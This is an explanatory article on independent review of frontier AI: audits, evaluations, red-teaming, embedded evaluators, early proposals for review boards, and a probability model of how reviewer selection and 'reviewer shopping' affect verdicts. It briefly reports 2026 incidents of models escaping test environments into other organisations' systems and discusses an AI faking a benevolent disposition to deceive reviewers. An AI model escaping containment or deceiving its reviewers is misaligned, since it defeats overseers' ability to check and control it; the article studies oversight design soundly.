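# Independent Review of AI Development: How Reviewers Are Chosen and How the Choice Affects Their Verdicts

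## What independent review of AI development is

Independent review of AI development is the examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds it, by people whom that organisation neither employs nor controls. These reviewers are variously called testers, evaluators, auditors or inspectors. They may query a model, read internal records or interview staff, and they report to the developer, a government or the public. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a few companies build.

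A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and which safeguards are unfinished. It also earns money by releasing the model, so it has a reason to understate the risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not solve this problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An outsider with nothing to gain from the release could, in principle, examine the confidential evidence and vouch for what the developer says about it. The public would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, so it matters who chose the reviewer and why.

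### Kinds of checking

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can write and run software by itself, and has promised in its safety policy that the model will not help amateurs break into computer networks. If the developer's own staff test that promise, the check is first-party. If a bank tests the model before signing a contract to use it, the check is second-party, because the bank has an interest as a buyer. The developer does not control the bank, but the bank will test what matters to a bank and has no particular reason to publish the results. A third-party check comes from someone who neither builds the model nor plans to use it.

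Independence requires more than being outside the company. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluator, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. A rival developer is free of the company's control but has an obvious stake in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, and Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs could review one another's models (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026).

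Checks also differ in what the checker does. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. For the model in the example, an evaluator might set up fifty imitation company networks and count how many the model breaks into on request. Someone still has to decide whether that number is acceptable. Red-teaming is more open-ended: people act as attackers and try any method they can think of to get past the model's safeguards. If they succeed, they have proved that a weakness exists, but if they fail, there may still be weaknesses that they lacked the skill or time to find.

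An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public cannot see. The auditor in the example would take the safety policy as the standard, ask for the test logs, check that the version the staff tested is the one going on sale, and find out whether anyone overruled a warning. Brundage and colleagues divide such work into verification, which determines whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation in a broad sense, which covers companies as well as models.

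An audit needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Her objection is strong for the most serious question, whether a model might escape human control, because nobody has a settled way to measure that. It seems weaker for routine promises, such as limits on who may open the files that hold an unreleased model.

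Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, so that a buyer can rely on the certificate without reading the evidence. AI developers already hold certificates for information security, but these mainly cover how safely a company stores customers' data and reveal little about whether its model would help a criminal. Certificates also become outdated quickly because companies alter models soon after they are tested.

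A licence is permission from a government to do something, and the government can withdraw it. A state might license developers or individual models, but in the debate over outside review, licensing usually means licensing the reviewers. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a reviewer is competent to do a defined kind of work. These distinctions matter in practice because a developer that hires two red-teamers for a week and then announces an "external audit" is greatly overstating the review it paid for.

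### The chain of a review

A review has five steps: someone appoints the reviewer, the developer grants access, the reviewer runs tests, the reviewer issues a verdict, and someone acts on it. Selection is most visible in the appointment, but people make choices at each later step too.

At present, the developer usually chooses its reviewers. Its criteria may be good. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for evaluators with expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong and no equity in the company they examine. Anthropic also decided who met those criteria, and in October 2026 it announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Reviewers also select themselves, because an evaluator that refuses to sign a confidentiality clause never gets to run a test.

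The developer then decides what the reviewer may see. With black-box access, the reviewer can only send the model queries and read its answers. With white-box access, the reviewer can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and the computations behind an answer. The developer separately decides whether to share details of the training process and company records. When the reviewer gets access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside testers often worked on the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such testing could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, including an incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo has an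 interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a company with an employee's access. Still, the point about timing is hard to dispute, since a tester who arrives in the last week before release will not see what the model did during training.

During testing, the reviewer makes most of the choices about what to examine. A team of hackers will look for ways to break in and may never check whether the model gives dangerous medical advice, so whoever picks the team also picks, perhaps without noticing, which risks get attention. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can still substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

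A reviewer's verdict can be more complicated than pass or fail. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A buyer who wanted a yes or no would have to decide which finding to act on.

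The developer often decides how much of a verdict the public sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or strike out any passage, though it struck out nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that later terms let METR publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic kept a right to redact non-public information, however, and used it heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions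 had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust much of its reasoning without seeing it.

Finally, the developer may respond to the verdict by fixing a fault or postponing the release, or it may go ahead anyway. A government, a customer or an insurer may also take the verdict into account. Brundage and colleagues note that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then corrected before release. Under a voluntary arrangement, though, the developer can also ignore a report, or quote the more positive of two reports. Some system cards, the documents companies publish with their new models, do not name the outside evaluators, which makes it difficult for anyone to follow up.

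### Internal audit and board committees

Companies also call some of their own checkers independent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, includes both internal and outside checkers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. Only the external auditor or evaluator provides independent review. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

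The internal team resembles what other industries call internal audit, a corporate function with roots in the 1930s. Internal auditors examine how well a company manages its risks and report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe this reporting line as the source of the auditors' independence. It makes them independent of the managers whose work they examine, but the company still pays them and receives their findings. Hiring an outside firm for the job makes only a limited difference, since the firm still works for the board. If internal auditors approved the release in the example, their approval could reassure the directors, but the bank and the public would have little more than the developer's own word.

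Internal auditors can still do things that external reviewers find hard, because they are there all year and in principle have unrestricted access to information. They can check whether the logs record what they should, whether only authorised people use an unreleased model, and whether managers followed the rules for stopping a release. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about systems and procedures to last longer than assurance about a model's behaviour, which degrades quickly as attackers find new methods. Checking systems and procedures also requires fewer AI specialists, who are scarce. An internal audit team can also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

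A board safety committee has authority that no auditor has. Its members can demand reports and, where the company's rules allow it, delay a release. They could also take over choosing the outside reviewer from the executives whose product is under review. But they seldom examine a model themselves, and most of what they know about it comes from managers and auditors. As directors, they also owe loyalty to the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on boards. As Gomez and colleagues explain, companies that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessing.

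### From the 2023 survey to the reviewers of 2026

Specialists accepted the principle of outside review some years before there was much of it. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society about what those companies should do. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied. Of those who answered the question on third-party audits, all but one (98%) agreed somewhat or strongly that the companies should have their models audited.

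That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the survey team chose people for their availability and willingness to take part as well as their expertise, and the respondents agreed with almost everything. On average, 85.2% of them supported each of the 50 practices in the survey. Support also depended on who would do the reviewing. Scrutiny of one lab by another had a mean score of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.8 for third-party audits. Schuett and colleagues took the results as encouragement for companies to commission audits, which would leave the choice of auditor with the company. Agreement that outsiders should review AI development does not settle who they should be, and a badly designed system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

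At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing as they define it, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist for frontier AI. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, contracts were usually confidential, and a few developers accounted for most of the activity. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes audits and works on standards for them but does not conduct them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

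In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models had got outside their test environments and, in some cases, into other organisations' systems. In September, leading developers called for embedded evaluators, and within weeks evaluators from METR were working inside Anthropic.

Government institutes, non-profits and private firms now carry out independent reviews. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, by agreement with the developers. They have public standing, and some developers have given them more than black-box access. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can keep enough experts or move as fast as the industry. METR has the deepest access of the non-profits and says it takes no funding from frontier developers. However, Curi reported that some White House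 officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top companies.

Private firms include Irregular, which assesses models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients. The largest sums come from Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture, which each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

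Under the EU code, developers whose models could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing. In the United States, the federal process was still voluntary in September 2026, when Curi described the contest over who would become the recognised evaluators.

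## The first proposals for outside reviewers and the objections to them

More than a decade before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, people were arguing about who could competently review an AI project. The debate was about hypothetical machines that might rewrite their own software until they were far more intelligent than humans. Much of it took place on mailing lists and web forums, between people who disagreed about what such machines would be like. Several of their arguments about reviewers hold regardless of who was right about the machines.

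### Yudkowsky's objection to a review board

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that planned to build a safe AI itself and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a design for "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. In a section on regulation, he considered and rejected a review board of prestigious scientists.

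Yudkowsky conceded that a board could do some good without understanding the subject better than the best researchers, or even the average ones. It would only have to be more competent than one of the leading projects, which it could then correct. But the board would also have authority over the other projects, and would impose its ideas on people who understood the problem better. Yudkowsky doubted that the gain was worth the resulting "chaos". He preferred to rely on competition, in which the smartest researchers would run the most advanced projects and would also be the most likely to make an AI safe. He asked why a committee that could not work out how to build an AI would be able to work out how to make one friendly.

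This comparison overlooks the difference between designing something and checking it. A mathematician can find a mistake in a proof she could never have written. A useful reviewer has to notice something the project has missed, and different knowledge or less attachment to the design may be enough for that. The condition is therefore too strict as a general rule. It is closer to right when reviewers have no settled tests and can judge a design only by understanding all of it, as in 2001.

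Yudkowsky's trust in the leading projects also fits poorly with his own forecasts. Elsewhere in *Creating Friendly AI* he predicted that faster computers would steadily reduce the talent needed to build an AI, but not the talent needed to make it safe. He wrote that with enough computing power, any good programmer might manage to build one. Some leading project would then very probably be less competent than a decent board, which was his condition for the board to be useful. And because he thought that a single badly made AI could end human life, the weakest leading project should have worried him more than the average one. Leading projects can also make serious mistakes, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 showed.

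The amount of "chaos" a board causes depends on its powers. Yudkowsky had in mind a board that could enforce design requirements. Every proposal he had heard would require some supposedly unbreakable feature, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and he thought such features would make an AI less safe. He also feared that official backing for any one theory, including his own, would hold back research. A reviewer who can only publish findings cannot force a bad design on a good project, although developers will still be tempted to build whatever earns a good report. Yudkowsky favoured informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing, and he thought lists of design features and test problems could help them. An outside reviewer with no power to stop a project is fairly close to what he favoured.

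Yudkowsky's objection about surface features is harder to answer. An inspector can check whether a self-copying machine encrypts its own blueprint, because the encryption is either there or not. With more effort, an inspector could check that an AI contains the components his theory called for. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers had not deceived themselves in what they taught it, which he thought safety also depended on. He compared a law on AI safety to one requiring modular code, meaning code divided into self-contained parts. A programmer who does not understand the idea will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He concluded that no law could both be objectively enforced by a court and guarantee a friendly AI.

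This is a convincing argument against checklists, and it applies today whenever an auditor confirms that a company has a safety policy without checking whether the policy works. It is weaker against a reviewer who runs the system and tries to make it fail, because failures under test are direct evidence of what the system does. The argument also applies to the choice of reviewers, since fame and seniority are surface features too. Much of Yudkowsky's scorn for "elderly but distinguished" scientists is an objection to picking reviewers by reputation. A board of the best working researchers would avoid that objection, but in a small field most of them would work for the projects under review or for their competitors.

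### Hibbard's inspectors

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that Yudkowsky had ignored politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he wrote that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. The organisations that could afford the largest computers would decide what the most powerful AIs were for, however well-meaning the researchers were. Hibbard expected corporations to build AIs that pursued profit, and governments to build ones that pursued political and military power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation on these organisations, including an agency to monitor AI development. He also complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, so a wealthy developer could interpret them to suit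 itself.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied by email within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that history taught the same lesson about the good intentions and competence of governments. He argued that few people want to destroy the world, so the main danger was that someone would do it by accident. Hibbard's plan assumed that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe, and Yudkowsky did not believe they could. He admitted that he could not write such guidelines, and said that any he wrote would protect only a project whose researchers understood enough to have written them unaided. He also thought there was no chance of forcing an unwilling developer to build a friendly AI.

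Yudkowsky and Hibbard were partly talking about different machines. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene, and he was willing to leave other powerful software to ordinary politics. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and an AI like that. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, thought this was the key disagreement, since regulation and careful peer review could only matter if progress was gradual. So far, progress has been gradual enough for companies to release a long series of improving models and for outsiders to test many of them.

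Writing under the same subject line on 26 May, Hibbard (2003) addressed the question of competence by pointing out that governments had employed very able people before, on the Manhattan Project and in medical research. He also put the burden of proof on the developers, who would have to satisfy inspectors that their design was safe. Inspectors would therefore not have to work out an obscure design alone. He added that if some brilliant designers refused to cooperate, equally brilliant ones would agree to.

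Shifting the burden of proof helps with obscure designs, because a design that nobody can explain fails by default. It does not help an inspector who cannot tell a sound explanation from a persuasive one, and the developer, who knows more, chooses which explanation to offer. Hibbard also foresaw AIs too complex for any human to inspect, and proposed that AIs already known to be safe should check the designs of new ones. All the later checks would then depend on the human verdict on the first AI in the series.

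Yudkowsky had meanwhile challenged advocates of regulation to propose one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. By his account, none he had met had been able to do so. Hibbard (2003) sent a draft on 29 May, warning that he had no practical experience of regulation and that professionals would have to refine it.

The draft rule covered any machine that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15, which he intended to be low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a human and high enough to exclude most other software. Covered machines had to start with human happiness as the only thing their learning rewarded. They would measure it with a program that experts in human behaviour had trained to recognise happiness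 in faces, voices and body language. Owners of large learning systems with harmless uses could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would verify how they used the systems.

Hibbard described two ways to enforce this. Under the stricter, only a government project could build machines above the threshold. Under the looser, the government would also license private projects and embed inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both cases the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review. To catch secret projects, he suggested that powerful chips should stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, and that the police should recruit informers.

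Parts of Hibbard's proposal now look far-sighted. AI companies began to accept embedded evaluators in 2026, though by agreement and without the burden of proof he wanted to place on them. His threshold of 10^15 operations per second now looks too low, since a single data-centre chip of the mid-2020s can perform about that many low-precision operations. Hibbard knew the threshold might fail, and the "wild cards" he thought could upset his plan included a program that reached human-level intelligence on 10^11 operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

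The goal the rule prescribed is a worse problem. A machine could be dangerous even if an inspector confirmed that its rewards came from an approved happiness detector. A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI that is trained to make humans smile and goes on to cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Honest and competent inspectors would have correctly certified that AI as complying with Hibbard's rule. This would have been a false pass, a favourable verdict on an unsafe system, and better inspectors could not have prevented it because the fault was in the standard.

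Hibbard did not say how to choose the inspectors. The only body he named was the National Academies, whose existing members elect new ones largely for past achievements. The Academies resemble the committee of distinguished scientists that Yudkowsky had rejected two years earlier. Neither suggested how to find out whether such people could recognise an unsafe AI.

### The Last Judge

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and should act where those wishes agreed. He called this humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Because the method might work as designed and still have terrible results, he considered letting the programmers look at the predicted outcome before they set the AI irrevocably in motion, or having them appoint a "Last Judge" to look at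 it for them. The judge would answer only yes or no, and the AI could go ahead only after a yes.

He limited the judge to a yes-or-no decision because he thought that anyone who could adjust the outcome would in effect rule the world. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A refusal would leave humanity no worse off than before.

A veto gives its holder little influence only if the holder can use it just a few times. If the programmers respond to each veto with a new version, they and the judge are choosing among versions, and a choice among k options carries log₂ k bits of information. Yudkowsky thought that three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, might be acceptable. He warned against trying sixteen, or 4 bits. By then, he thought, the programmers would be looking for the future that suited them.

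Yudkowsky wanted the judge to be tolerant and broad-minded because he thought any much-improved future would horrify people from the past. Many Americans of 1800, including most opponents of slavery, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and a judge with their prejudices might have vetoed all the changes of those two centuries. But a tolerant judge could make the opposite mistake and approve a bad future. Yudkowsky imagined a judge who sees bereft parents weeping, reads wise philosophical justifications for what has happened to their children, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. He admitted that if he wrote ten such dilemmas, he would not get ten correct answers.

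The essay gives no procedure for choosing the Last Judge. The programmers could make the choice themselves, put it to a vote of their team or delegate it, so the judge would owe the appointment to the people whose work was under review. Yudkowsky called the role "nontrivial to set up safely" and said the problem deserved its own essay. He was not sure the AI would need a judge at all, because a better theory might provide another means of verification.

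Some years later, a participant in an online discussion suggested giving a single additional veto to the Singularity Institute's donors. The AI would extrapolate the donors' wishes as it did everyone else's and weight each donor by the share of their income they had given. Another participant asked whether donors could then gain influence by earning less. The suggestion at least identifies who would hold the veto, but the donors already believed in the project enough to pay for it.

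### The dispute over supervising the Singularity Institute

In December 2010, the institute was asking the public for money, and some readers wanted to know who oversaw it. Its supporters and critics argued online about whether outsiders should supervise its work, or at least examine a finished AI before anyone switched it on.

One defender of the institute was not worried that the makers of a friendly AI would secretly design it to favour themselves. They would gain little, because the AI would do so much for everyone, and the extra instructions might introduce a fault or be discovered. The defender did worry about faults in general, and thought the only way to reduce that risk was to have many qualified people examine the design closely. Though torn, the defender favoured secrecy, because if word got out that a powerful AI was nearly complete, outsiders who did not understand it would meddle,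 and spies might steal enough to build a dangerous version.

The point about selfishness assumes that the AI will work as promised, which is what an examination is supposed to find out. It offers no reassurance about a developer whose AI is merely profitable. Finding faults does conflict with preventing leaks, though, because each added examiner raises both the chance of finding a fault and the chance of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each examiner independently has a 20% chance of spotting a particular fault and a 2% chance of leaking the design. Five examiners have a 67% chance of finding the fault and a 10% chance of a leak. With twenty, the chances are 99% and 33%. Real examiners with similar training tend to miss the same faults, so adding more of them helps less than these figures suggest, while each still brings a new chance of a leak. This is a reason to prefer a small group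 with varied backgrounds.

Other participants tried to reduce the conflict. One suggested supervising the work as it progressed, which would make the final examination faster and more thorough. Another proposed letting trustworthy people study the code in a controlled place without being able to take it away. This would limit what an examiner could leak, but someone would still have to decide who is trustworthy.

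Critics were also challenged to explain how anyone could verify that "nine people in a basement" were trustworthy. One critic quickly proposed paid peer review by independent experts, open accounts, progress reports, a public roadmap, and an independent examination of any AI before it ran. The reply was that most of these measures would show that the institute was using its donations properly, and that only the examination addressed the danger of a bad AI. The other measures were cheap and would have exposed a fraud, but not a sincere group making a fatal mistake, which Yudkowsky considered the more likely threat.

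Some people in these online discussions wanted dedicated teams of testers. One pointed to a group that wrote software for NASA, where the testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with the programmers. Another pointed to cryptography, where dozens of teams submit competing designs and then attack one another's. An advantage of such an open contest is that nobody needs to certify an attacker who succeeds. As with red-teaming, though, failed attacks prove little unless the attackers were good. One contributor, who sketched a hierarchy of building and testing teams, noticed that the top team would need its own validation team, which someone ought to validate too. Certifying the testers therefore also depends on the competence of whoever certifies them. These checks need not go on forever, since testers may be much easier to judge than the AI they test, but each one leaves some doubt about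 the verdict.

### Review boards in the academic literature

Academic writers proposed giving review boards legal powers but said less about who would sit on them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner had suggested a law under which a federal board would review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson later proposed an international treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other line of research. If there was, states would have to regulate the research or even temporarily prohibit it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the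 powers of both bodies but not how either would choose its experts.

The omission matters a good deal for Wilson's treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy found no consensus among AI experts about when AGI might arrive, and concluded that expertise in the field did not seem to make such predictions reliable. Some well-known researchers thought AGI too remote to worry about, while others expected it within decades. Whoever appointed the treaty's experts could therefore largely determine the level of concern in advance, even if every appointee was qualified.

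In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) proposed boards to review AI research, modeled on the university institutional review boards that approve medical and social research on human subjects. Projects that might lead to AGI would face restrictions ranging from supervision and limits on funding to a complete ban. For a narrower task, Yampolskiy and Fox did describe the reviewers they wanted. Before anyone put a question to an AI in a sealed computer, "trained AI safety engineers" would check that the question was safe. These engineers would need to know the AI's design, how its makers had confined it, and the latest work on machine ethics. But the article proposed AI safety engineering as a new field, so a board at the time would have had very few such engineers to appoint.

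Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that an AI more intelligent than its reviewers could outwit them, so they expected review to help mainly while AIs remained below human level. They also warned that an AI might fake a benevolent disposition if it was better at deceiving people than people were at checking it. The surface features Yudkowsky described came from programmers who misunderstood what they were doing, but in this case the system under review produces the reassuring appearance itself, and even an expert who tests its behaviour may be fooled.

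Online critics of the article asked who would run the boards, who would make sure that such powerful bodies could be trusted, and whether the burden on researchers who complied would let someone less careful build AGI first. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey reported further difficulties. Nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI, so a board would struggle to say which projects it should review. Industries with money at stake would lobby, and developers who saw the rules as a nuisance might follow only the letter of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation in general, because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes, but they thought the best form of regulation was unclear. They also described John McGinnis's opposing view that governments should fund research into safe AGI and not regulate at all. A government that did so would need much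 the same expertise as a review board, because it would have to judge which research was likely to make AGI safe.

Sara Jordan, who taught public administration at Virginia Tech, complained that people kept calling for review boards without designing one. Her *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) drew on three kinds of committee that already existed in American research, for human subjects, for laboratory animals and for biological safety. She thought the biosafety committees were the best model. They arose in the 1970s, when scientists were alarmed about the unknown effects of recombinant DNA, and they sort experiments by risk so that the most dangerous get the closest scrutiny. An AI committee would likewise sort projects into four risk groups and send the riskiest to a federal committee. A public register would list the projects. Jordan left Congress to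 decide which agency should be in charge.

Under existing rules, Jordan reports, a human-subjects board needs at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a community representative with no tie to the institution, and people with conflicts of interest may not take part. A biosafety committee also needs at least five members, who together must have the relevant expertise, and at least two must come from outside the institution. For AI, Jordan wanted experts in programming advanced systems to have real power on the committee, as veterinarians have gained on the animal committees. She also wanted the committee to include people who would speak for the AIs' interests, and said that sufficiently autonomous AIs might one day sit on it themselves.

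These rules are more definite than anything in the earlier proposals, but they would not produce independent reviewers. A five-person biosafety committee can have three members who work for the institution whose experiments it approves. That may be tolerable at a university, where a member from the chemistry department gains little from a colleague's experiment in biology. It would be much less tolerable at a company with one main product. The federal government provides some check, because research institutions must formally promise to follow its rules on human subjects and the public can verify that a board meets the basic requirements. Jordan acknowledges that this does not make all boards review research the same way.

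For years there was little experience to test these designs against. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) reports that theoretical proposals for AI review committees had discussed membership, meetings and scope, but none was based on observing a board at work. Companies that set up boards soon found that membership was contentious. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) recounts that Google's external advisory council met strong resistance because of some of its members. Google dissolved the council in April 2019, less than two weeks after announcing it. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company, which makes Tasers, announced plans to mount them on drones.

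A university board fared better, partly because it controlled access to money. *ESR* (2021) describes an Ethics and Society Review board whose approval researchers needed before they could receive grants from a major AI funding programme at their university. The board considered harms to society, which ordinary human-subjects boards do not cover. It most often raised harms to minority groups, the range of people researchers had consulted, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of the researchers were willing to go through it again. However, they needed the board's approval, and their answers show that they accepted the process. A record of the harmful projects the board caught or missed would be stronger evidence of whether it worked.

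## How doubt about the reviewer affects the verdict

A favourable verdict is worth little if the reviewer would have passed anything. Most people who rely on a verdict did not choose the reviewer and cannot check the work, so they have to judge how likely the reviewer was to catch a problem. A small probability model shows how much the verdict's value depends on that judgement.

### A model of a single review

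Assume that a system is either safe or unsafe and that the verdict is either a pass or a fail. Before the review, an observer thinks the system is safe with probability s. Safe systems pass with probability a, whoever reviews them. Unsafe systems pass with probability b if the reviewer is good and c if the reviewer is poor, so b and c are the two false-pass rates. The observer cannot tell which kind of reviewer the developer has, and gives probability q to its being a good one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a system is safe if it has passed:

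P(safe | pass) = s·a / (s·a + (1−s)(q·b + (1−q)·c))

The values s = 0.8, a = 0.95, b = 0.10 and c = 0.95 are illustrative and do not describe any real reviewer. Out of 1,000 systems, 800 are safe, and either kind of reviewer passes 760 of those. A good reviewer also passes 20 of the 200 unsafe systems, so 760 of the 780 passes, or 97.4%, are correct. A poor reviewer passes 190 of the unsafe systems, so only 80% of the passes are correct, and a pass leaves the observer's confidence unchanged at 80%. If the observer thinks good and poor reviewers are equally likely, the expected number of false passes is 105, and a pass raises confidence from 80% to 87.9%.

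| Chance that a reviewer is good (q) | Chance the system is safe after one pass | After one fail | After a pass that the developer picked from up to three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.4% | 18.2% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 87.9% | 29.6% | 81.8% |
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The drop from 97.4% to 87.9% matters to a cautious user because the remaining risk rises nearly fivefold, from 2.6% with a good reviewer to 12.1% with an even chance of a good one.

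A reviewer's false-pass rate depends on access as well as skill. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the next, they spend months and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked test results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. An excellent reviewer with a few weeks and a query interface may therefore be a poor judge of whether the developer is hiding something.

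Observers depend less on q when they can read the evidence, because they can check some of the reasoning themselves. They could check little of the reasoning in the October 2026 assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it. METR said that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have read it differently.

### When the developer chooses which verdict to show

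The last column of the table describes reviewer shopping, in which a developer looks for the reviewer most likely to pass its system. The developer may try up to three reviewers, drawn independently from the same pool, and show the public only a pass. With a half-good pool, an unsafe system has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, and a safe system almost always gets one, so a published pass raises confidence that the system is safe only to 81.8%, barely above where it started. Someone who knew that the pass came after two fails would put the chance that the system is safe at about 7%. If the developer had to publish all three verdicts and all were passes, the figure would be 96.0%.

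A veto over publication, such as the one Anthropic held over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, lets the developer withhold fails, and the public cannot tell a suppressed fail from a review that never took place. If the developer has only one reviewer, the veto does not weaken a published pass, because the reviewer still had to reach that verdict.

In theory, buyers can protect themselves by assuming that a seller who discloses no result got a bad one. Sellers of the best goods disclose their results to stand out, so buyers think less of everyone who has not disclosed. The next-best sellers then have a reason to disclose too, and so on. The economists Asseyer and Weksler trace this "unraveling" argument to work from around 1980. It works only if buyers know that a result exists. A public register that listed each review before it started would tell them this, and would also expose a developer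 that had used two other reviewers without disclosing it.

Reviewers may have their own reasons for disclosing little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*. A single dominant AI reviewer might likewise report only that a model passed, even if it knew that one model had passed easily and another barely.

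Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This result applies only partly to AI, because the certifiers in his model never misjudge quality and a seller therefore cannot get a false pass by trying another one. When reviewers make mistakes, more competition also gives a developer more chances to find one who will wrongly pass its system.

### Why a doubtful verdict can still be useful

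An unreliable verdict cannot make an observer's decisions worse on average if the observer knows q and can ignore the verdict. This follows from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result decades earlier in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

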